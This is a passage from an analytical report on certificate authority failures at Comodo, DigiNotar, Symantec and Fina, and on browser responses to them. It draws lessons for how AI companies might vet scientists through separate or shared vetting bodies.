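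Comodo called the attack a new kind of threat. Alden said the company had guarded against partners that did their checks badly, but had not adequately considered that someone might take over a partner. Just under 9% of its registration authorities could order certificates without Comodo itself checking that the applicant controlled the domain. This partner was one of them because it had done the work well, knew its few customers and spoke their language. Comodo could also flag requests for high-value domains, but it had switched this off for a small number of partner accounts, presumably including this one.

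The critics replied that Comodo had already had a warning in 2008. A bug report by nelson records that Eddy Nigg, who ran a rival authority, reported obtaining a certificate for a Mozilla domain through a Comodo reseller that year. Comodo then said it had added its own domain check "in the vast majority of cases". Some on the mailing list now accused it of lying. Markham thought that unfair, since 91% is a vast majority. But the remaining 9% were enough for an attacker, because a certificate from the least protected partner works as well as one from any other.

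Brian Smith (2011), a Mozilla engineer in the same discussion, listed simple checks that could have prevented the attack. Comodo could have tested control of each domain itself, or had a person review requests for famous names before approving them. It could also have connected to each site and seen that the site already had a certificate from another authority. Its software should have refused "global trustee" outright. Smith also wanted to flag requests from an unexpected country, but Ben Bucksch objected that a German company's owner might be working in Italy.

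The attacker's identity matters less here than Comodo suggested. Governments' interest in false certificates was already known. In 2010, Soghoian and Stamm's *Certified Lies* had described how a state could compel an authority to issue them. As Schultze argued, a thief after bank passwords could have used the same login. After the attack, Comodo took over all its partners' checks, and Mozilla left Comodo's roots in Firefox.

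### The link to DigiNotar

In September 2011, after the DigiNotar attack became public, new online statements strongly suggested that the same person was responsible for both that attack and the one on Comodo, according to Boing Boing (2011). The writer described himself as an individual Iranian who had chosen to help his government monitor people's communications. These statements are weak evidence by themselves because they were made after the news broke. The script that DigiNotar's staff found on 20 July is better evidence because it contained a phrase from the Comodo attack and the DigiNotar break-in was still secret at the time.

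Still, the phrase shows only that the DigiNotar intruder knew the earlier attacker's wording, which an accomplice or imitator could also have known. The two attacks had similar targets and both involved Iranian addresses, but the same would be true of almost any attack meant to help spy on Iranians. One person may well have obtained both sets of certificates, but others could have carried out the mass interception, which required access to Iranian users' traffic as well as a stolen certificate.

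### Bounded and unbounded compromise

Browser makers responded to the Comodo attack by blocking nine certificates. After the DigiNotar attack, they blocked almost everything the company had issued, a step that Edge (2011) called unprecedented. The Comodo compromise was bounded, meaning that the issuer could list every false credential and had good reason to think the list was complete, while DigiNotar's was unbounded. Gutmann had warned Appelbaum (2011) in March, months before the DigiNotar break-in, that an unbounded compromise was possible.

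Comodo could make its list because the attacker only placed orders and never reached the machines that signed the certificates and recorded the results. But Comodo could not tell from the records whether a partner had checked each applicant honestly. Van Brouwershaven worried that there were older false certificates for ordinary websites, which would not stand out as Google's did. Mozilla had asked Comodo in March, before he raised this, to audit the other certificates that had recently come through the same partner and to contact the organisations named in them. At worst, Comodo would have had to recheck every unexpired certificate its partners had approved. That would have been a huge job, but Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, had the list it needed.

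## Poor oversight without a break-in: Symantec, 2009 to 2017

According to Google, Symantec issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015, under brands that included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Browser makers lost trust in Symantec because it issued certificates carelessly and supervised its partners poorly. Nobody has shown that an attacker broke into its certificate business, or that any of its bad certificates harmed a user.

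Much of the evidence is in Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of alleged failures with Symantec's answer and Mozilla's conclusion for each. Symantec confirmed that the list was accurate, though it often disagreed about how much a failure mattered. Markham (2017), in *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, sorted the sixteen entries by seriousness. He called six major and struck out three for lack of evidence.

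### Test certificates for google.com

A certificate authority needs certificates to test its own software, and it can safely issue them for domains it owns. From 2009, staff at VeriSign's certificate business, which Symantec bought in 2010, also issued test certificates for domains that belonged to other companies, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without asking the owners or checking who controlled the domains.

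Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) blamed individuals who had broken company policy. Software testers had misused a tool that requested certificates automatically, and the staff who should have reviewed the requests had not limited them to domains Symantec owned. Symantec later added that some reviewers had requested test certificates themselves. It dismissed three employees, but Mozilla thought the numbers suggested that the practice was common at the company.

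Symantec insisted that the certificates had never put anyone at risk. It said the testing tool created a private key for each certificate and destroyed it in memory, so nobody could have used the certificate to impersonate Google. This argument is good if the tool worked that way. But Mozilla wrote that Symantec's staff would have had access to the private keys, and Google asked for an outside auditor to check whether employees could have seen the keys, or used the tool to get a certificate for a key of their own (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*).

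### How public logs exposed them

One of the certificates was for www.google.com, and Symantec itself had entered it in a public Certificate Transparency log. An issuer cannot quietly delete entries from these logs. A domain owner who finds a certificate it never ordered knows that something has gone wrong, even if the issuer says nothing. A log can also expose a certificate that nobody has used, which Chrome's warning in the DigiNotar case could not do.

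Symantec logged this one automatically because it was an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which an authority issues only after a more thorough check of an organisation's legal identity. At the time, most authorities that used the logs recorded only EV certificates.

Symantec wrote in its 2015 report that it "first discovered" the problem on 18 September. But in April 2017 it told Mozilla that it had learned of the problem on 16 September, from an outside report.

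Symantec said it then reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates, going back to 1995. On 2 October 2015 it announced that it had found 23 improper ones, affecting five organisations. Sleevi wrote that Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work" and sent them to other browser makers on 6 October. Symantec reopened its investigation two days later. On 12 October it reported another 164 certificates for domains with 76 different owners, and 2,548 for domains that nobody had registered. (Sleevi gives the second figure as 2,458, so one of the figures may have two digits swapped.) In March 2016 Symantec found another six.

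The count grew partly because the first review had left out a set of test certificates. Symantec's update did not explain the omission, and Google asked it to. Most of the increase came from a rule change that Symantec had overlooked. Until April 2014 the CA/Browser Forum allowed ordinary certificates for unregistered domains, and Symantec tested with invented names such as symantectest01.com. When the Forum stopped allowing this, Symantec did not update its testing policy, and its staff kept issuing these certificates for another 18 months. They were less dangerous than the others because there was no website to impersonate. But Symantec was a founding member of the Forum and should have noticed the change.

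Sleevi was concerned that Symantec could not work out the scope of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, or risk warnings in Chrome. After that, outsiders could search Symantec's new certificates themselves.

### Four partners with the power to issue

Symantec also let four companies issue website certificates on its behalf: CrossCert in South Korea, and Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur in Latin America. Medin (2017) explains in *Symantec Response T* that these partners offered local language skills and knowledge of local business. Each could check an applicant, approve the request and have Symantec's systems sign the certificate. Nothing in the certificate identified the partner, as with Comodo's reseller.

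On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, which he had found by searching the public logs for certificates containing "test" or "example". Symantec determined that 127 were its own and that CrossCert had issued all of them. It suspended CrossCert's issuing rights that evening and revoked the 31 that were still valid the next morning.

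A week later Symantec (2017) explained where the 127 certificates came from. In 2016 CrossCert had started giving customers trial certificates, without consulting Symantec, so that they could check whether their systems accepted Symantec's roots before buying. It put "test" where the organisation's name should be. These trials accounted for 94 of the certificates. CrossCert had issued 12 more for its own testing and 21 for customers' tests between 2010 and 2012. Someone had apparently left out the dot after "dev" in one of the trial certificates, which was issued for the unregistered domain dev119money.com.

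Symantec's software was supposed to prevent this by flagging requests that contained risky words such as "test" and blocking them until an authorised person cleared the flag. CrossCert's managers cleared the flags, and its staff issued the certificates. The software did not flag the requests for three other certificates because they contained "example" but not "test".

Symantec told Mozilla that nobody there reviewed the logs of cleared flags, even occasionally. The filter was deliberately cautious and most of its flags were false alarms, as Medin pointed out, so a single cleared flag would not have looked suspicious. But a reviewer would easily have spotted 93 certificates from one partner within three months with "test" as the organisation's name.

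After the 2015 incident, Symantec retrained its own staff but not its partners, reasoning that the partners had no access to the misused testing tool. This was a narrow reading of the incident, because CrossCert's managers made the same mistake without the tool when they assumed that a test certificate did not need the usual checks. However, CrossCert's staff had already passed exams on Symantec's ordinary training, which required full checks for every certificate, so another course might not have stopped managers who were authorising exceptions.

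### Audits that existed on paper

Symantec used automatic checks for technical matters such as key length. Symantec (2017) told Mozilla that it relied on yearly outside audits to find out whether partners had properly checked their applicants. The audits followed a scheme called WebTrust, and each partner had to be audited against two sets of criteria, one for running a certificate authority in general and one for the Forum's Baseline Requirements, the rules for website certificates.

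CrossCert had a clean report from Ernst & Young Korea for the year to June 2016. Medin argued that no such audit could have caught the 127 certificates, because CrossCert had issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016. That is true, but the audit was also weak because the auditor examined only 25 certificates. If one certificate in a hundred had been faulty, a random sample of that size would have contained no faulty certificates more than three times out of four.

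The audit also left out some of the intermediate certificates under which CrossCert could issue. Ernst & Young first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed them all, and later that CrossCert had disclosed them but cut the audit's scope to save money. Ernst & Young's report did not mention the omission, and Symantec noticed it only in 2017. The omission probably had little to do with the audit missing the test certificates, because 99 of the 114 that someone questioning Symantec had traced came from an intermediate that the audit did cover.

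A better audit might have found that CrossCert kept incomplete records of its checks. For some certificates, it had not fully logged the required telephone calls, so nobody could confirm that they had taken place.

Certsuperior used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. When Deloitte took over, it found that badly trained staff were issuing certificates, people without proper clearance had access to certificate requests, and the network did not separate the machines used for checking from the rest. Certsuperior had scanned only its public website for security holes, and its published rulebook was illegible. Symantec gave it 90 days to fix these problems, and Deloitte then confirmed that it had. But nobody reviewed the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime until Symantec decided to close the whole programme.

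A licensed auditor had given Certisur clean audits, but they covered only the general criteria. Certisur had never had a Baseline audit, although the rules had required one since 2013. Certisign's audits looked acceptable to Mozilla, apart from one that was overdue, but Symantec complained that Ernst & Young's Brazilian firm had used outdated criteria and sent a letter with contradictory dates.

Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, was the last chance to catch these gaps. KPMG checked whether Symantec had received its partners' reports and what opinions they contained, but Symantec later admitted that both companies had overlooked the missing audits. Mozilla also noticed that a bad report on a partner did not lead to a reservation in Symantec's main audit, so a browser maker that read only the main audit would not have learned of Certsuperior's problems. Mozilla concluded that the other partners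 had avoided CrossCert's mistakes by luck.

### The rest of Mozilla's list

Other entries concerned Symantec's own systems, or customers to whom it had given issuing power:

| Finding | Symantec's answer | Mozilla's view |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four partners issued EV certificates without an EV audit | It rechecked the information, which met the rules | It should have blocked them from doing so again, and did not report the problem at the time |
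| Symantec signed a certificate that made browsers trust the US government's whole certificate network, including unaudited issuers | Browsers ignored limits written into the certificates; it let the signature expire | It investigated for two years without telling Mozilla |
| Five large customers, Google and Apple among them, had intermediates of their own, and some lacked proper audits | Audits for Aetna and UniCredit took too long, so it moved them to other arrangements | Symantec was too slow, but Mozilla knew something of this and did not object |
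| UniCredit kept issuing certificates that broke the rules | It allowed time for a transition, then revoked UniCredit's intermediate when the bank issued another certificate | It was too indulgent for too long |
| Symantec twice used SHA-1, an obsolete signature method, after the deadline | The first orders predated its check; a technical fault caused the second case | The first mistake should have led it to the second |
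| Its own audits for 2015 and early 2016 listed failures such as unreviewed logs and unauthorised staff who could issue certificates | It fixed some at once, but others took months | Mozilla had raised no objection in 2015, so those failures alone could not justify action |

Mozilla dropped some complaints against Symantec. One critic alleged that a customer could take control of another customer's certificates by altering a web link. Symantec could not reproduce the fault, and Mozilla found no compelling evidence to contradict the company.

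Another complaint was that Symantec had promised to recheck the certificates of its four current partners but not those of earlier ones. Mozilla dropped it because Symantec said those companies could not issue website certificates. However, in its April 2017 answers, Symantec listed six former partners whose checks still supported 340 active certificates, and it had no audits for any of the six, so the complaint may have deserved more attention. Mozilla also dropped an entry about poorly audited intermediates, but Markham restored it four days later, after Sleevi objected that their audits did not cover the Baseline Requirements.

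Mozilla praised Symantec's response, including its closure of the partner programme, as "swift and comprehensive". That seems fair for CrossCert, which lost its powers on the day of Ayer's post, but a little generous for the rest. Symantec took until 12 February to announce that it would end the programme, and the other three partners did their last checks in April.

### 127 or 30,000

On 23 March 2017 Google announced that the number of mis-issued certificates had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000". The next day Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading", in a statement quoted in CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec-Issued Certificates Amid Misuse*. Symantec told customers that the correct number was 127, according to Dark Reading's *Symantec Seeks to Quell CA Customer Concerns over Google Warning*.

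Google's announcement did not explain the figure, and people replying to it asked where it came from. Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, took it to mean everything the partner companies had issued. This is almost certainly right. Symantec reported in April that the four partners' checks supported 31,489 active certificates. It had also started to recheck them:

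| Partner | Active certificates | Rechecked by April 2017 | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | 8,459 | 200 |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | 4,316 | 228 |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 8,685 | 34 |
| Certisur | 2,935 | 1,550 | 12 |
| Total | 31,489 | 23,010 | 474 |

About 2% of the rechecked certificates, 474 in all, had errors. These were in addition to the 127, which had all expired or been revoked by then. Many of the errors may have been harmless, such as misspelled company names and addresses that were out of date because Mexico City had changed its official name. But Symantec also counted certificates for which it had too little supporting documentation. It revoked all 474 and did not report that an impostor had obtained any of them.

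The recheck was also more reliable for CrossCert than for the other three partners. Symantec redid the checks for each CrossCert certificate as if it were a new request. For the others, it reviewed the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable given the state of some of their audits. Symantec could have missed checks that a partner recorded but never made, so the low error rate at Certisign is weaker evidence than it looks.

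The 127 were certificates that CrossCert had demonstrably issued against the rules, while the 30,000 or so were certificates for which Symantec could not show, without further work, that anybody had checked the applicant properly. Most of the 30,000 were probably accurate. In Google's defence, an accurate certificate can still break the Forum's rules, which cover how an issuer makes its checks and who audits them. But Google wrote of a growing "scope of misissuance", which many readers naturally took to mean 30,000 proven cases. Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates*, for example, reported that Google had said roughly 30,000 certificates "were improperly issued".

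Symantec was right to object to that impression, but its own figure of 127 certificates was also misleading. When Symantec gave customers that figure, it already knew that CrossCert's records were incomplete, and it had promised to review every certificate the partners had issued.

The public logs had exposed the test certificates because anyone could see that "test" was not a real organisation, and Google could recognise a google.com certificate it had not ordered. But nobody could tell from a log entry for an ordinary Korean company whether CrossCert had ever telephoned that company.

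Like Comodo, Symantec still had a list of the certificates it had signed, so it could repeat the missing checks. It was less clear whether the certificates should stay valid in the meantime. Medin argued that mass revocation would disrupt customers and that an issuer should use it only for clear security risks. Sleevi replied by citing the Forum's rules, which require an authority to revoke a certificate promptly once it learns that it issued it improperly.

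Sleevi seems right about certificates that Symantec knew were defective. The rule less clearly covered certificates whose only problem was missing evidence. With no sign of an attacker, rechecking was a sensible way to spare honest customers. But it was slow, and three months after Ayer's post Symantec still had about a fifth of CrossCert's certificates left to recheck.

### Google's case against Symantec

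Under its policy, Google expects every certificate authority to check control of domains, review logs for unauthorised issuance and protect its systems, among other things. Google argued that Symantec had fallen short of these expectations, and its argument did not depend on all 30,000 certificates being false. Symantec had let at least four companies use its systems to issue certificates and had not supervised them enough. When it received evidence of their failings, it did not recognise how serious they were or disclose them in time. Google also had to ask repeated questions to get the facts, and this was the second such episode in two years.

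Symantec replied that Google had singled it out. It said that all major authorities had mis-issued certificates and that several were involved in the case that started the investigation. This was partly true, since fewer than half of the suspicious certificates in Ayer's search were Symantec's. Mozilla also accepted that other authorities had made some of the same mistakes, such as using SHA-1 after the deadline. But Google objected mainly to Symantec's repeated errors and poor supervision, and isolated errors elsewhere did not answer that objection.

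Symantec also stressed that, to its knowledge, no customer had been harmed. That counts in its favor, since nothing like the interception in Iran happened here. But a browser maker has to decide whether to accept the certificates an authority will issue next year, and past luck is weak evidence about those. Sleevi wanted to know whether Symantec understood how serious the problem was, had responded properly, and had specific plans to prevent another, and he thought it fell short on all three.

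In late April Symantec offered outside audits of its active EV certificates and its partners' certificates, and quarterly audits of its own operations. A disappointed commenter in Markham's thread asked why anyone should accept "more audits" and a "promise to do better" after this history. That was a little unfair, because Symantec was promising a check of every partner certificate instead of a small sample. But it had made a similar promise in 2015, when it expanded its yearly audit to confirm independently that no other problems remained. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the phased removal and cited a "continuing pattern of issues". By then Symantec had agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

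## Why one bad issuer exposed everyone, and how a single issuer differs

DigiNotar was tiny compared with Symantec, but a false Google certificate from either company was equally useful to an attacker. Google had never hired DigiNotar, and buying its own certificates from a more careful authority could not have protected its users in Iran, because their browsers accepted a certificate for google.com from any authority in the root store.

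HTTPS was therefore only as secure as the weakest authority on the list, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, the EU cybersecurity agency's analysis of the DigiNotar attack. The arrangement dates from when the web had a handful of authorities and hardly any secure sites. It also gives a website little reason to pay for a careful authority, since an attacker can exploit a careless one instead.

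### How many issuers could vouch for Google

The best-known count of trusted certificate authorities dates from July 2010, a year before the DigiNotar break-in. For *An Observatory for the SSLiverse*, Eckersley and Burns (2010) collected certificates from web servers across the internet for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They found 1,482 authority certificates that Windows or Firefox would accept, belonging to 651 organisations. The root stores included far fewer organisations: Mozilla had 124 roots from about 60, and Microsoft had more than 300 from over 100. The other organisations appeared on intermediate certificates that led back to one of those roots.

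Phillip Hallam-Baker, who wrote Comodo's blog post about the 2011 attack, later called the figure of 650 authorities a "zombie lie". He argued that most of these organisations controlled no signing key and were customers for whom an authority had set up a separate intermediate certificate. Stradling (2020), in *The EFF 650 CAs lie*, counted only organisations that controlled a key and found about 170.

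Stradling's count is the better one for key theft or a takeover like DigiNotar's, but 170 is too low for attacks like the one on Comodo, where the attacker needed only a partner's password. ENISA noted that the larger authorities worked with hundreds of resellers.

The number of trusted root certificates today depends on the browser. Mozilla trusted 144 for websites in October 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs*). For spring 2026, Wilson (2026, *Mozilla News*) listed 13 root removals and 11 withdrawals of website trust, which would leave between 120 and 133 if Mozilla added none. Microsoft's list has 346 roots, according to *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a post on the certificate security blog Unmitigated Risk. There are fewer organisations than roots, because many organisations have several.

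Even a browser maker can lose track of who is able to sign certificates. The Japanese authority SECOM (2026) reported that it had issued a cross-certificate, which links one authority's certificates to another's root. This link led Chrome to trust existing issuers run by outside companies. SECOM knew that it had to notify Chrome before creating new issuers of this kind, but had not applied the rule to existing ones that it connected later.

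### The chance that at least one fails

Suppose there are n issuers, each with the same chance p of a serious breach in a given year, and that a breach at one makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. A single issuer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is what remains:

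1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n = 100 issuers has a p = 0.5% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance that none is breached that year is 0.995^100, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one breach. Each issuer would be breached once in 200 years on average, but a browser that trusts all 100 would face a breach about every two years.

In the argument over the figure of 650, Dukhovni (2020) asked whether the exact number mattered much and supposed it was about 65. At the same p, the chance of at least one compromise is 28% with 65 issuers, 57% with 170, and 96% with 650. The count therefore matters a good deal, but the danger isn't small even with 65 issuers.

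The 0.5% figure is illustrative. For a rough comparison, Unmitigated Risk's *Safeguarding Internet Trust* (2024) reports that browser makers or operating systems have withdrawn trust from a major authority every 1.23 years on average. Across 170 issuers, that is also about 0.5% per issuer per year. The match is partly luck, because an authority can lose trust without a break-in, as Symantec did, or remain trusted after one, as Comodo did.

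The formula also treats breaches as random accidents, but attackers can look for the easiest target. Unmitigated Risk (2025) points out that they can search the public certificate logs for small authorities with a record of mistakes. If they find one with almost no defences, the precautions of the other 99 don't help.

### Five companies and one shared body

This is weakest-link risk because any one of the many issuers can expose everyone, so each issuer added to the list makes a failure more likely. A shared vetting body would bring concentration risk instead. Attackers would have only one issuer to target, but if it failed, vetting would fail at the same time for every company that relied on it.

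Suppose five AI companies vet scientists separately, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of a breach that lets an attacker use its hazardous capabilities. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%. If all five instead rely on one body with the same annual chance of a breach, the chance is 0.5%.

The expected number of open companies is 0.025 in both cases. With separate vetting, each of the five companies has a 0.5% chance of being open, and with the shared body there is a 0.5% chance that all five open together. Breaches are more frequent with separate vetting, but nearly all of them open only one company, whereas a breach of the shared body opens all five.

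A third arrangement is closest to the web. Five vetting bodies might operate, perhaps one in each of several countries, with every company accepting credentials from any of them:

| Arrangement (illustrative, each issuer at 0.5% a year) | Chance of any breach | Expected number of companies opened | Chance that all five open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company vets for itself | 2.5% | 0.025 | about 3 in a trillion |
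| All accept one shared body | 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.5% |
| All accept any of five bodies | 2.5% | 0.12 | 2.5% |

The third arrangement combines the drawbacks of the other two, because breaches are as frequent as with separate vetting and each one exposes every company. The certificate cases are therefore a stronger warning against a long list of interchangeable vetting bodies than against a single one.

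Whether a shared body is better than separate vetting depends on how much harm an attacker can do with one company's model. If the five companies' models are about equally capable, an attacker may need only one, and access to the other four adds little. The shared body is then worse only if its chance of being breached exceeds the chance that at least one company is breached, which is 1 − 0.995^5, or about 2.5%. That is almost five times the 0.5% chance for a single company.

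If the attacker needs two companies, shared vetting becomes the riskier arrangement. He might need a second so that he can split a project and neither company sees enough of it to become suspicious, or so that he has somewhere to go when the first bans him. With separate vetting, the chance that two or more companies are open in the same year is about 0.025%, a twentieth of the shared body's 0.5%. Needing only one company seems more realistic for a lone attacker with one project, but he would be more likely to need two if companies watched users closely after admitting them.

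The most important assumption behind these results is that separate vetting offices fail independently. They could easily fail together. All five companies might buy identity checks from the same supplier, or rely on the same university to vouch for applicants, so an impostor with one stolen university login could get past all of them. In the extreme case, where the five always fail together, separate vetting has the same 0.5% chance of a breach as the shared body and also opens all five companies at once. The break-even then falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. Real companies would be somewhere between these extremes. The expected number of open companies stays at 0.025 in every case, because expected values add whether or not the failures are linked.

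The sums also assume that all issuers are equally secure, that a breach exposes a company completely, and that all breaches last equally long. A shared body could afford better security than a small company's vetting team, but it might also attract more attackers, so its p could be higher or lower.

### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

On the web, a bad issuer is kept from reaching everybody mostly by differences between root stores. A Croatian authority, Financijska agencija (Fina), tested this by accident between February 2024 and August 2025, when it issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a public DNS service at that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the incident. Millions of devices use 1.1.1.1 to look up where websites are. Anyone impersonating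 it could read their queries and send them to the wrong machines.

The issuer Fina had only about 201 unexpired certificates, less than 0.00002% of the total according to Unmitigated Risk, but software that trusted Fina accepted its certificates for any address.

The software that trusted Fina was mainly Microsoft's. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, made the certificates public on 3 September 2025 and noted that Fina's root was in Microsoft's programme. Ben Wilson of Mozilla replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina. Cloudflare confirmed that Microsoft's root store included Fina by default and that those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. The false certificates could therefore work against Edge and other software that used Microsoft's root store, but not against Firefox, Chrome or Safari by default.

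Nobody has found evidence that the certificates were misused. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key and control of a victim's traffic. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare looked for past diversions of traffic to 1.1.1.1 and found none, but said it could not reliably detect interception closer to the user. About 60% of the queries to 1.1.1.1 were unencrypted, so an attacker who intercepted those could read them without a certificate.

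The cause resembled that of Symantec's test certificates. Perincic explained in Fina's own account, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, that staff had made the certificates for internal tests and entered the address by mistake. He counted 13, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina's published rules had allowed such tests since 2019, and Fina left test certificates out of the samples it drew for internal checks. It also issued certificates without linting, an automatic check for errors.

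Fina had entered the certificates in the public logs, so anyone could have found them for a year and a half. Cloudflare runs a service that searches those logs for its customers, but it did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports from outsiders before they noticed Zhang's. Microsoft began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

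### Relying parties that choose for themselves

Microsoft's list differed from the others beyond this case. In *Certificate Root Stores*, Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou found 432 root certificates in Microsoft's list, 247 of them exclusive to it. Apple's had 159, with 7 exclusive, and Mozilla's had 158, with 10 exclusive. In the formula, n was therefore larger for Windows users than for Firefox users, so Windows users had a higher chance, other things being equal, that an issuer they trusted would fail.

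Browser makers can limit the number of issuers they trust by weighing how useful each one is. Google's Chrome Root Program accepts an authority only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it, and may remove one that does not serve browser users broadly. Microsoft also requires "broad value", a test that Unmitigated Risk argues Fina clearly failed. That seems right for the typical Windows user, who gained nothing from Fina and took on a small risk. Fina's customers would disagree, because visitors whose browsers don't trust Fina see a warning instead of the website. Fina's absence from Firefox doesn't mean that Mozilla foresaw the mistake.

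Trusting fewer issuers lowers the chance of a breach but makes browsers depend even more heavily on a few organisations. According to Unmitigated Risk, seven organisations accounted for about 99% of unexpired certificates in September 2025, and the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt alone had 47%. If each issuer had a 0.5% chance of being breached in a year, a browser that trusted only those seven would face a 3.4% chance of at least one breach, compared with 39% for a browser that trusted a hundred. Dependence on large issuers was already a concern in 2011, when ENISA thought that an authority of Comodo's size, with roughly a quarter of the market, might be too large to fail.

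Relying parties also need to be free to reject an issuer. EU lawmakers considered making browsers accept every issuer of website certificates that a member state had approved. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) reports that Mozilla's entry requirements are stricter and more open to public scrutiny than the EU's. It also describes an amendment meant to preserve browser makers' freedom to protect web security. Fina was on the EU list of approved issuers, so a duty to trust that list could have extended Fina's reach from Windows to every browser. A law that made AI companies accept a particular vetting body would remove the same protection.

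### Limits on what an issuer may vouch for

Browsers can also contain a bad issuer by accepting its signature only for certain names. A browser maker or a parent authority can impose these limits, called name constraints, for example by restricting a Croatian issuer to addresses ending in .hr. If browsers had restricted DigiNotar to .nl, they would have rejected the false Google certificate, although Dutch government websites would still have been at risk.

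A rule limiting Fina to ".hr" domain names would not have blocked its certificates for 1.1.1.1. The certificates combined that address with names such as test1.hr, and under the certificate standard a restriction on domain names does not cover numerical addresses unless they are explicitly included.

Name constraints offer less protection against issuers with customers everywhere. Comodo sold certificates worldwide, so restricting it by country would not have excluded Google, Yahoo and Skype. Restricting the small national authorities would still help those companies, because fewer issuers could then vouch for them.

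*Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) covers two limits that website owners can set themselves. With Certification Authority Authorization (CAA), an owner publishes a DNS record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. The authority must check this record before signing, so CAA can stop an honest issuer's mistake but not an intruder who controls the signing server. With DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE), the owner publishes which certificate is valid, and the visitor's software checks the site's certificate against that record. This would work even against an intruder at the issuer, but only if the DNS answers are signed.

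A limit that the relying party must enforce protects only the users whose software enforces it. Symantec learned this from the certificate it signed for the US government's network. Programs that reuse Mozilla's root list have a similar problem. Filippo Valsorda, replying to Wilson's announcement, warned that developers would copy the list as a plain file and lose the restrictions attached to some roots. Mozilla's *CA/Included Certificates* cautions that the list's source file omits some of these restrictions.

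Browser makers can also limit what an issuer's certificates are used for. Since June 2026 Chrome has required the roots it already trusts to be used only for website certificates. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish authority, reported that seven certificates under one of its roots broke this rule. Chrome set 30 September as the cutoff for trusting newly logged certificates from that root, and Firmaprofesional decided to ask browsers to remove the root.

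AI companies could use both kinds of limit. A company could accept a national body's credentials only for scientists who work in that country, but this kind of limit would have little effect on a single body that serves everyone. Limits by capability would work for either kind of body. The company might let the body's credential unlock moderately hazardous tools and make its own check before unlocking the most dangerous ones. An attacker who wanted the most dangerous tools would then have to defeat both checks. If each has a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in 40,000. The chance would be higher if the company's own check consisted of telephoning the university that vouched for the scientist, because both checks would then depend on the same university.

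## Withdrawing trust from an issuer, and who bears the cost

When an issuer fails, browser makers must decide which of its certificates to keep accepting. Most of the certificates belong to customers who did nothing wrong, and a customer whose certificate stops working loses visitors until it gets another. If browsers keep accepting the certificates, their users risk encountering false ones. The number of honest customers a browser maker has to cut off depends largely on what anyone still knows about the certificates the issuer signed.

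### Four ways to stop accepting certificates

The mildest response is to block only the certificates known to be false, which harms nobody except the attacker. This requires their serial numbers and a good reason to think the list of them is complete. It worked for Comodo's nine certificates but failed for DigiNotar in July 2011 because the list was incomplete.

An issuer that can't list its false certificates may still be able to list its genuine ones and reject everything else. DigiNotar switched its status server to such a list on 1 September. This approach blocks false certificates that nobody has found, provided they aren't in the issuer's records, but it also cuts off any honest customer whom the issuer forgot to record.

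Browsers can also refuse an issuer's new certificates while still accepting those it issued before a cutoff date. The issuer loses future sales, but its customers don't need another supplier until their certificates expire. This suits an issuer that has become careless, but it is a poor response when an intruder has taken control of the issuer, because some of the certificates issued before the cutoff may be the intruder's.

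A cutoff also requires browsers to know when the issuer signed each certificate. They cannot rely on the date inside the certificate, because the issuer chooses it. Mozilla records that Symantec backdated a certificate in the winter of 2013 to 2014, which the rules allowed as long as the issuer was not trying to evade a technical control. Public certificate logs are better evidence because the log operator supplies the timestamp.

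A browser maker can remove an issuer without knowing its individual certificates, but it has to find every route by which they lead to a trusted root. Microsoft needed two attempts with DigiNotar. On 29 August it took two DigiNotar roots off its trusted list (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). This did not affect DigiNotar's government certificates, because they led to a root that belonged to the Dutch state. About a week later Microsoft declared all DigiNotar certificates untrustworthy and put DigiNotar's authorities, including one for government certificates, on a list that Windows rejects (Microsoft, 2011). Every DigiNotar customer then needed a new certificate, even those DigiNotar had checked carefully.

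### Three outcomes

| | Comodo | DigiNotar | Symantec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What browsers rejected | Nine certificates | Everything it had issued | Everything from its old systems, in stages |
| How long it took | About a week from the attack | About a week from exposure, and longer for some Windows users in the Netherlands | 19 months from Google's first proposal to the release of Chrome 70 |
| Which customers needed new certificates | None | All of them, many within days | All who still used the old systems, over several months |
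| What became of the issuer | It stayed in the root stores | Bankrupt on 20 September 2011 | It sold the business to DigiCert |

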